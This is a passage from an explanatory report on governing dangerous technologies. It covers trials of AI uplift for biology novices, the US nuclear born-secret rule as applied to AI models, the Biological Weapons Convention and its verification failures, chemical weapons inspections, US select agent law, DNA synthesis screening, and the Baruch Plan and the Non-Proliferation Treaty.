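Meetings followed at the Institut Pasteur, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the people who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. A brief from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, quoted by the United Nations University (UNU), describes the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of mirror cells that can reproduce as extraordinarily high. Restricting only the cells would let chemists continue to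 study the molecules for medicine.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, followed by stronger government action. Voluntary restraint is easiest while the technology is far off and few people stand to gain from it, and would be much harder to maintain if a laboratory came close to succeeding.

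### Does AI help beginners in the laboratory?

If a lack of unwritten skill holds amateurs back, an AI model that can answer questions at every step might help them overcome it. Researchers have begun to test this in controlled trials.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance for novices in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

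| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the work, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models gave good instructions for routine procedures but often got genetic sequences and materials wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

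Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It also tested beginners working alone with models that are well over a year old. It is good evidence that mid-2025 AI did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence about what a trained team could do with today's models.

Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised their accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be a ratio of odds, while accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. Even with AI, the novices got most answers wrong, and on one long-form virology test they did no better than the control group.

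*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares these trials, reports 57 novices in the computer study. It also lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts and a 2025 laboratory trial with only eight people, neither of which found a significant benefit. In another trial, people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it. These ratios are not directly comparable because the trials set different tasks and scored them differently.

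People with some university training may also be a greater concern than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that they could benefit more from AI because they ask better questions and can spot bad answers. The same review reports that AI agents beat the median human expert on some digital tasks, including laboratory automation. If machines take over more of the manual work, performance on digital tasks will better predict what someone can do in a laboratory.

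### When an AI answer is a nuclear secret

The born-secret rule may already apply to AI. The Department of Energy's regulations on Restricted Data (*10 C.F.R. Subpart B*) extend to "any person who might generate" such information. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model could produce Restricted Data by combining public facts, much as Morland did, and that its developer could be liable for communicating it.

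The offence requires intent or reason to believe that the data will harm the United States or help a foreign country. Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren inferred this mostly from the danger of the article, not from the editors' motives. A court could reason the same way about an AI company, especially one that has publicly warned that its models might help people make weapons. That would unfortunately discourage companies from warning about the risk, since the most open ones would be the easiest to prosecute.

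They also distinguish between closed and open models. A company that keeps its model weights private can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only a dangerous answer would be Restricted Data. If the company publishes the weights and users can extract the dangerous information, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data, and the company could not recall them.

All this rests heavily on one trial court opinion that no higher court reviewed. No court has decided whether a company "communicates" an answer that its model writes for a user and no employee has read. The question left open in 1979, whether the Constitution allows the government to restrict such speech at all, would also come up again.

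The rule also complicates safety testing. A company's staff usually do not know which nuclear facts are secret, so they cannot tell whether a model has revealed one. A government expert who marks an answer as correct may be confirming a secret, as officials did in the *Progressive* case. Developers therefore need a secure place to work and help from people with security clearances.

Since April 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, to assess its models. Together with the department's laboratories, they built a classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. It was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, and Anthropic had begun using it on some of Claude's traffic by August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).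 That figure is a poor guide to how well the classifier would catch someone who disguised a question.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and open this kind of testing to smaller developers, who lack the large companies' contacts. They would give priority to open models and to AI systems that can do research on their own. But they doubt that restricting information will work for long if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, and they suggest concentrating on later steps towards a weapon. For nuclear weapons, the obvious later step is getting fissile material, which an AI model cannot supply. The born-secret rule does not cover biology, although most of the trials with novices have been about it.

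## Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

Biology has no material as scarce as plutonium and no secrecy law like the US law on nuclear data. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) therefore bans hostile purposes rather than particular microbes. It has 189 members, according to UNODA, but no inspectors. The Carnegie Endowment likens it to a "gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

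### Purpose, type and quantity

In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, members promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification (UNRCPD, *Biological Weapons*, a page from a UN disarmament office). Peaceful purposes include preventing disease and protecting people against attack. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver these agents for hostile purposes.

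Lawyers call this test the general-purpose criterion, and the American statute of 1990 follows it. Under the test, a government would struggle to justify holding tonnes of anthrax bacteria for peaceful purposes.

The criterion suits a technology that people use mostly for good. Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, and doctors inject it to treat muscle spasms. A ban on the toxin itself would have deprived patients of a medicine. The criterion also covers organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972, such as mirror bacteria, so members don't have to amend the treaty every time biology advances.

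The drawback is that breaches are hard to prove. If a country has promised to declare all its plutonium, an IAEA inspector who finds undeclared plutonium there has found a violation, but an inspector who finds anthrax bacteria still has to work out what they are for. The same tank can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and quantity is weak evidence because a small culture can be grown into a large one. Article I also does not mention research, so a government could do much of the work before anyone could show that it had begun forbidden development.

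Defensive work is the hardest to judge, since testing a defence can mean making a version of the threat. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American agencies had tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and built a small production plant from commercial equipment, to learn what an enemy could do. Officials considered the projects defensive and therefore lawful, but a foreign government that discovered them would have had to rely on the officials' assurance that they were defensive.

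A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation Russia wanted. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. Since any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, the procedure is of little use against them or their allies.

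### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union, one of those five, carried out the largest known violation. It was also one of three governments, with the United States and Britain, entrusted with keeping the BWC's official records. In April 1974, two years after signing the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, an agency that supposedly worked on civilian medicine. Biopreparat grew into a network of research institutes and production plants with 30,000 to 40,000 employees, and its scientists used new genetic engineering methods to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. A small group in the General Staff, the 15th Directorate, ran the military side, according to slides on the programme's history published by CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland.

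Soviet work on germ weapons lasted about 65 years, and for at least seventeen of them, from 1975 to 1992, it violated a treaty in force. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed some of the scientists involved, contend that Soviet officials expanded anthrax production partly because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, but its intelligence services had fed Moscow false information about American weapons work. This may have reinforced the Soviet belief, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the historians' book. The lack of inspectors made Soviet cheating easier and left the United States with no good way to show that it was not cheating.

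In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory but could not prove it. The proof came after the Soviet Union collapsed, when a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson visited the city and showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military compound.

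Two defectors revealed the size of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. In January 1991, British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites that he had identified. Their hosts evaded questions and kept them out of some rooms, but the experts left more suspicious. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992.

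President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States. Experts visited several non-military sites, but the three governments could not agree on terms for visiting military ones, and the arrangement had lapsed by the mid-1990s. Three Russian defence ministry laboratories have never opened to outsiders. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the resulting state of knowledge "ambiguous and unsatisfactory". Since 2021, the US State Department has assessed in its compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

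### Why the 2001 protocol failed

In 1995 the BWC's members began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement that would provide some means of checking compliance with the treaty. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise text. About fifty countries, nearly all of those taking part, accepted it as a basis for finishing the talks (Rissanen 2001, *A Turning Point to Nowhere*).

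Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, set out what the draft would have added to the treaty.

| | BWC alone | BWC with the draft protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Annual reports, which are patchy or missing | Compulsory, with measures against states that do not file |
| Routine visits | None | Visits to declared sites chosen at random |
| Unclear declarations | No procedure | Written questions, then a meeting, then a visit if necessary |
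| Suspected violations | Consultations or a complaint to the Security Council | The same consultations, then an investigation on site |

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and told the other delegations that no changes could make it acceptable. His speech, reproduced in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), is still the fullest official case against inspections for biological weapons.

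Mahley's main argument was that too many facilities could be relevant to the treaty for any list of them to be complete. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept opening, closing and moving. The draft would therefore cover an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection. Most visits would be to countries with large biotechnology industries, the countries he thought least likely to cheat.

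Pearson and colleagues, three British academics, replied that a typical developed country would have to declare only tens of facilities. Both figures could be right, because Mahley counted every site that someone could misuse, while the draft required declarations only for the most relevant ones. But a government that wanted to cheat could use a site it did not have to declare. To address this, the draft let another member request an investigation, though even Pearson and colleagues expected such investigations to be extremely rare.

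Mahley also doubted that visits would reveal anything. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce accurate or complete information. Supporters of the protocol thought he was setting the wrong standard. Brazil argued that no treaty could be foolproof, and Australia that the protocol would make cheating harder even if it could not rule it out. Pearson and colleagues compared the draft with the existing treaty, which had no visits. They pointed out that the United States had itself called for compulsory measures and short-notice visits in 1994, and had since submitted only 16 of the more than 450 working papers.

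The third American concern was that visits would expose secrets. Visitors to a drug company might learn its production methods or capacity, and visitors to a defence laboratory might learn where the country was vulnerable. The draft let a host restrict what visitors saw, but Mahley feared that a company using this right would appear to be hiding something. Australia thought the safeguards were adequate, and an article published by the Arms Control Association before the rejection called the text generous on every point that Washington considered critical.

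The visits to Biopreparat give each side some support. Experts learned something from walking through the buildings, even with uncooperative hosts. But they also had a defector's directions, which inspectors on a randomly chosen visit would not have. This suggests that visits are most useful for following up intelligence, and that the protocol's routine visits would have been its least effective part.

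The other countries could have finished the protocol without the United States. They decided against it because the United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, and diplomats expected China and Russia to stay out as well. The talks ended in the early hours of 18 August. Delegations could not agree on a final report, mainly because some wanted it to blame the United States by name.

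American opposition was enough to stop the protocol, but the talks might have failed anyway. Some governments wanted weaker inspections, and some wanted members to abolish their separate export controls in return, which Western countries would have refused. According to Rissanen, some participants suspected that others had hurried to endorse the compromise because they expected the Americans to reject it.

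### A second attempt

The members did not seriously return to verification until December 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the convention. The group had sixty working days over four years to cover seven subjects, from scientific advice to compliance, and it can decide only by consensus.

By December 2025, when the group was supposed to finish, its members had formally agreed on about half of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). They gave themselves another year. By the end of August 2026, they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of it (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, and the group is to report to a conference of all the members in 2027.

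That percentage overstates the progress, because delegations have left the hardest questions until last and can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if they do not agree on the whole text. If adopted, the draft would set up a body to advise on science and another to organise help for poorer members. It would not create inspectors, but proposes a further working group to continue discussing verification.

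Members disagree about the goal of that discussion. Some want every verification measure to be legally binding, while others would accept a mix of binding and voluntary measures, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). In August 2026 the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" itself, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Members have also long disagreed about exports. Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment, while exporting countries want to keep making the final decision. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes this question as still deeply contested after the August session.

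Iran and Russia have raised the most objections. CBW Events (2025) regards Iran's objections as long-held policy and Russia's as procedural moves that prevent discussion. Russia's dispute over how observers may take part also kept the annual meeting of members from doing any real business in 2025, for the third year running. The chair opened and closed that meeting on the same day (CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025)).

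The United States now says it supports verification. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", as Responsible Statecraft reported. The Kremlin's spokesman praised the idea. A specialist blog was less impressed and titled its analysis *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2025). Software could probably help analysts search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for anomalies. But it would need data from governments that have not agreed to provide any, and someone would still have to establish what a suspicious laboratory was for.

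Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" if the last session fails. Some delegates have begun to talk privately about working instead through the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

### How inspectors check the chemical industry

The CWC also has a general-purpose criterion, the broad definition that the Supreme Court dealt with in *Bond*. Unlike the BWC, it adds lists of chemicals, called schedules. These determine what companies must declare and which plants inspectors visit, but they do not define the ban.

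| | What it covers | Example | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons and their closest ingredients, with few other uses | Sarin, a nerve agent | A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Dangerous chemicals with limited commercial uses | BZ, which incapacitates people | Firms declare them above set amounts, and inspectors visit the larger plants |
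| Schedule 3 | Dangerous chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | The same, with higher thresholds |
| Other organic chemicals | Plants that a government might convert to make weapons | Many ordinary chemical works | Firms declare the plant in general terms, and inspectors visit some of them |

A company reports its production to its government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. The OPCW chooses which plants to inspect and gives them notice, usually of a few days. Inspectors tour the site, compare the records with the equipment, and check that the plant is not making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They can take samples if they need to.

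Nearly 5,000 industrial sites are open to these inspections. In the years before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 a year, 169 of them at plants in the broad final category. At that rate, the average site would be inspected about once every twenty years, though inspectors go more often to plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals. Routine inspections this infrequent would probably not catch a company in the act, so their value lies more in deterring cheating at every declared plant.

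The CWC has a stronger tool for undeclared sites, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any place in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to stop it within twelve hours. The accused government may cover up sensitive equipment, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way.

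No member has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the treaty took effect. A government that did so might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and could expect a demand in return. Governments have used less confrontational methods instead. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited OPCW experts to identify the poison on British soil and did not demand an inspection in Russia. The OPCW investigated chemical attacks in Syria through special missions. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody knows how well one would work against a government determined to obstruct it.

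This system was possible partly because of how chemicals are produced. As Mahley explained in 2001, the ingredients of chemical weapons have legitimate uses, but it makes economic sense to produce them at only a limited number of plants. They are toxic and corrosive, so those plants need recognisable equipment. If inspectors found such a plant that a country hadn't declared, the omission would itself be suspicious. An undeclared room with a fermenter would be much less suspicious, since hospitals, universities and breweries all have good reasons to grow microbes.

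The difficulties of inspecting biology do not fully explain why the BWC has no inspectors of any kind, because the draft protocol that Mahley rejected was much less demanding than the CWC. Politics mattered too. Chemical companies helped negotiators design the CWC's inspections and tried them out at their own plants, whereas the main American drug industry association opposed routine visits under the BWC protocol. The OPCW now employs about 500 people, while the BWC's support unit has about four.

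### The man who ordered plague

Even a strong protocol would have dealt mostly with governments. In 1995 the United States discovered a large gap in its controls on private individuals.

Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with links to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria from a commercial culture collection by claiming to represent a laboratory. The collection sent them. Harris then telephoned to complain about the delay, and the staff found his manner suspicious and alerted the authorities. Police found the vials unopened in his car.

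Harris claimed to be researching defences against a biological attack. The 1990 statute, Section 175 of Title 18 of the US Code, did not help prosecutors, because nobody could show that he wanted a weapon. No law required individuals to get permission to possess plague. Prosecutors charged him with fraud for lying on the order, and a court sentenced him to eighteen months' probation.

Congress closed the gap in stages.

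- **1996:** It told the government to regulate transfers of the most dangerous agents. Laboratories that sent or received them had to register from 1997, but those that simply kept them did not.
- **2001:** Weeks after the anthrax letters, it made possession a crime if the type or quantity had no reasonable peaceful justification. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that the person wanted a weapon. The maximum sentence is ten years. Congress also barred certain people from holding listed agents at all, including convicted felons and fugitives.
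- **2002:** It extended registration to every laboratory that possesses a listed agent, with up to five years in prison for anyone who knowingly holds one without registering.
- **2004:** It set a minimum of 25 years in prison for knowingly making or possessing the smallpox virus without government authority.

The 2001 offence would have required Harris to explain why a private individual needed plague, but prosecutors could have convicted him under the 2002 rules without discussing his reasons. The United States kept the treaty's purpose test for the most serious crime and added simpler, lesser offences that depend on facts a court can check, such as whether a laboratory has registered.

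The American list has about sixty microbes and toxins, called select agents. The health and agriculture departments run the programme. A laboratory that wants to work with a select agent must register, name an official responsible for compliance, write a security plan and keep an inventory. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. Government inspectors visit, sometimes unannounced, and the laboratory must report any theft, loss or release. Laboratories that work with the most dangerous agents must meet extra requirements, including continually assessing whether staff are trustworthy. Roughly 230 organisations are registered, including universities, companies and government laboratories.

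The United States does have domestic inspectors for biology. They can do what Mahley thought international inspectors could not, because they inspect only organisations that have asked for permission to hold a listed agent and do not have to judge whether a foreign government is lying.

Registering a laboratory under these rules does not make it competent. In 2015 the US Army discovered that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had for years been sending live anthrax spores, which staff believed they had killed, to nearly 200 laboratories. The rules also work from a list, so they miss any organism that nobody has thought to add. The BWC's general-purpose criterion and the weapons offence in Section 175 are harder to evade because they cover unlisted organisms too, though a list is easier to enforce.

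### The Australia Group

The select agent rules apply only within the United States. Many governments harmonise their export controls through the Australia Group, which Pearson and colleagues describe as an informal gathering of like-minded states. Australia brought the group together in 1985, after UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and after it emerged that Western companies had supplied some of the ingredients. The members added biological items in the early 1990s. The group now includes 42 countries and the European Union.

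The group keeps common lists of weapons ingredients, chemical plant equipment, dangerous microbes and toxins, genetic material from those microbes, and biological equipment such as large fermenters. As with dual-use nuclear goods, a company needs a licence to export a listed item, and a catch-all rule covers unlisted ones. If one member refuses a sale, the others agree not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting that member first.

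Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group has no binding rules. China and Russia do not belong to it. Many developing countries see the group as a club of rich exporters that discriminates against them, and this argument helped make the protocol talks bitter. Iran objected in 2001 that the United States was treating an informal arrangement as equal to negotiated treaties.

The critics have a point about fairness, since the BWC also commits its members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. But the treaty forbids them to help anyone acquire a biological weapon, and a government cannot comply without checking what its companies export. The case for the group is weaker on practical grounds, because many countries outside it now make good fermenters, and someone who can isolate a microbe from nature does not need an export licence to get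 it.

### Screening DNA orders

Controls on samples are based on the assumption that a person has to get the organism from someone who has it. That became less true in 2002, when scientists in New York announced that they had assembled poliovirus from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Dozens of firms now make DNA to order for medical and agricultural research. Because customers send them the sequence they want made, these firms are well placed to notice a dangerous request.

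Screening has three steps:

1. **Check the customer.** The company confirms that the buyer exists, belongs to a real institution and has a plausible reason for the order.
2. **Check the sequence.** Software compares the order with databases of genes from dangerous microbes and toxins.
3. **Refer doubtful orders.** A biologist looks at anything the software flags, asks the customer about it if necessary, and refuses the order or contacts the authorities if the answers are unsatisfactory.

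The third step costs the most. Dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives, so the software raises false alarms, and a trained person has to resolve them. A company that screens carefully is slower and more expensive than a competitor that does not. This is the usual argument for making screening compulsory, and some firms that already screen have made it.

Most screening began voluntarily. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Companies outside it can follow their own rules, and a customer with bad intentions would presumably choose one of those companies.

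The US government has issued guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA since 2010, but has not made screening a general legal duty. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework under which federally funded scientists would have to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within ninety days, and they missed the deadline. His administration's AI plan of July 2025 again called for tying research funding to screening. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require suppliers to screen, whoever the customer is.

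Britain published its own voluntary guidance on good practice for suppliers and their customers in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for companies that sell certain synthetic DNA in the European Union. The European Parliament and the member governments must both approve the proposal before it becomes law, and companies normally get time to prepare after that.

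These three approaches differ in whom they bind. A funding condition binds scientists who receive grants, so it misses a buyer who pays with their own money. Guidance is voluntary for everyone. Only a law that binds suppliers covers the customer biosecurity officials worry about most, someone with no grant, no institution and no reason to volunteer for a check.

To test how well screening works, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's advance approval. Thirty-six suppliers sent the fragments, which were harmless as delivered. The result, published in 2024, shows that a supplier with a screening system can still miss an order designed to get past it. Turning the fragments into a virus would have taken considerable skill, and the test does not show that an ordinary criminal could have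 done it.

In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that screening software missed many AI-designed versions of toxins and other proteins of concern. The team warned the software's makers before publishing and helped them write improvements. The updated programs caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The team designed the proteins on computers and nobody made them, so it is uncertain how many would have been dangerous. The journal published the findings but let a biosecurity organisation control access to the most sensitive data, the kind of arrangement nobody had been able to set up in time for the bird flu papers.

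Screening also depends on customers needing a supplier to make their DNA. Several companies sell benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own, without placing an order that someone could check. The manufacturer can vet the buyer and build screening software into the machine, as the American framework of 2024 envisaged. Benchtop machines are still less capable than the big suppliers, which gives regulators some time to decide whether to license the machines as well as the orders.

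## Bargains between states, from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

National governments license the reactors, laboratories and exporters, so those controls work only as well as governments want them to. In 1946 American advisers proposed a system that would have trusted neither companies nor governments with the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, but the proposal failed within the year. The NPT, which governments accepted two decades later, relies mainly on international inspection of nationally run facilities, the method those advisers had rejected.

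### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world could control atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was its only physicist. The other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies.

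The five began with the obvious idea of banning the bomb, letting countries run their own nuclear plants and sending in inspectors. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), they concluded unanimously that this would not work.

The technical objection to inspecting national plants was that making nuclear fuel and making a bomb involve most of the same steps. An inspector would see mostly lawful work and would have to guess what the owner meant to do with the product. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the operators, because they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

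The consultants thought the human problems were worse. By one estimate, a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Inspectors would also have to keep track of a country's scientists, and probably its students. Few good people would want such an "immense and dreary task", and every check would imply that the host was cheating.

They proposed instead that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the uranium mines and run every plant with a military use. Countries and firms could still do safer work under licence, including research and running power stations. Inspectors could then treat anyone else's enrichment plant as a violation, whatever the owner intended. The idea depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Congress applied similar reasoning at home that August,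 when it made one commission the owner of all American fissile material.

The consultants also planned for the system's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its soil. The United States would give up its knowledge, factories and bombs in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures could shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the document became known, accepted such risks because the American monopoly would disappear anyway.

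Under the Baruch Plan, the Authority was to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history written with AI in mind, that making such fuel is not technically possible.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet answer

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the Authority but changed much of the rest. On 14 June 1946, he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a different plan.

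| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an international body would own | Uranium mines and all dangerous plants | Dangerous plants only; private firms could mine and refine | Nothing |
| Punishment for violations | Not settled | "Immediate, swift, and sure", with no veto | Each country's own law; the veto stays |
| First steps | Sharing information, then control of raw materials | A survey of resources, including Soviet ones | A ban on atomic weapons |
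| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a later stage, with no date | Only after controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Baruch cared most about stopping any permanent member of the Security Council from vetoing punishment, which might include an atomic attack. Acheson, Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without a vote, and abolishing the veto would not make them fight if they were unwilling.

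The order of steps was a more serious problem. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits before the United States gave up anything comparable, and the Americans could then have walked away with the information. Wallace compared this to asking a card player to show their only two cards before the other side decides whether to play. Gromyko's timetable had the opposite problem, because the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone had shown that the controls worked.

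In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention was enough to stop the plan, because it needed Soviet participation and the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

### Why the plan failed

Many people blamed Baruch for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe accept much of the criticism: he knew little about atomic energy, hired friends who knew no more than he did, and emphasized the veto so much in public that he could hardly back down. But they doubt that a better negotiator would have succeeded. They call the failure "overdetermined" because so many separate obstacles stood in the way.

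One obstacle was Stalin, who had committed to building a bomb after Hiroshima and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

Many American officials were no keener. They wanted the bomb to defend Europe after the army had shrunk, and they expected the United States to be its only owner for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project and sat on Acheson's committee, believed the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the good uranium ore it needed to build one. Even in 1949, only months before the first Soviet test, American intelligence thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, as Carl Robichaud recounts in Asterisk.

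Inspection also conflicted with security, and better leaders could not have avoided that conflict. Inspections thorough enough to reassure American generals would have shown them Soviet military secrets, perhaps including where to bomb. Iran raised much the same worry about its enriched uranium in 2026.

There is a good case that the Baruch Plan's failure was overdetermined, but it is hard to test. The negotiations happened only once, and Zaidi and Dafoe admit that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Gromyko's recollection came late, though it fits what the Soviet Union was doing at the time. Baruch's changes probably made it easier for Stalin to refuse a plan he would have refused anyway.

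### What each side gives under the NPT

After 1946 the United States first tried to keep nuclear technology secret, then began exporting it. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA, as part of a programme called Atoms for Peace. He presented it as a way to share the technology while limiting the spread of weapons. According to Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and draw attention away from its military side.

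The exports helped more countries learn the skills needed to build a bomb. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. A secret study by his defence secretary listed Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany among the likely candidates.

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, was the main response. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Those states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

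| Article | Who is bound | Main duty or right |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | Do not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help other states to get them |
| II | All other members | Do not make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | All other members, and every exporter | Accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use; export only under safeguards |
| IV | All members | May use nuclear energy peacefully; should share equipment and knowledge |
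| VI | All members | Negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
| X | All members | May leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten their supreme interests |

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty comes closer than any other article to dealing with private weapons. It forbids the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes companies and armed groups as well as governments.

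The treaty binds countries without nuclear weapons more firmly than those with them. A country without nuclear weapons must keep its promise from the day it joins, and inspectors check that it does. The nuclear states' promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament has no deadline, and no inspectors check whether they keep it.

Article IV also lets states run their own enrichment and reprocessing, which the 1946 consultants had thought fatal to international control. A member can lawfully come within what Robichaud calls "a screw's turn" of a weapon. Röhrlich attributes this to governments adopting the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

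### Why the superpowers wanted it and the others signed

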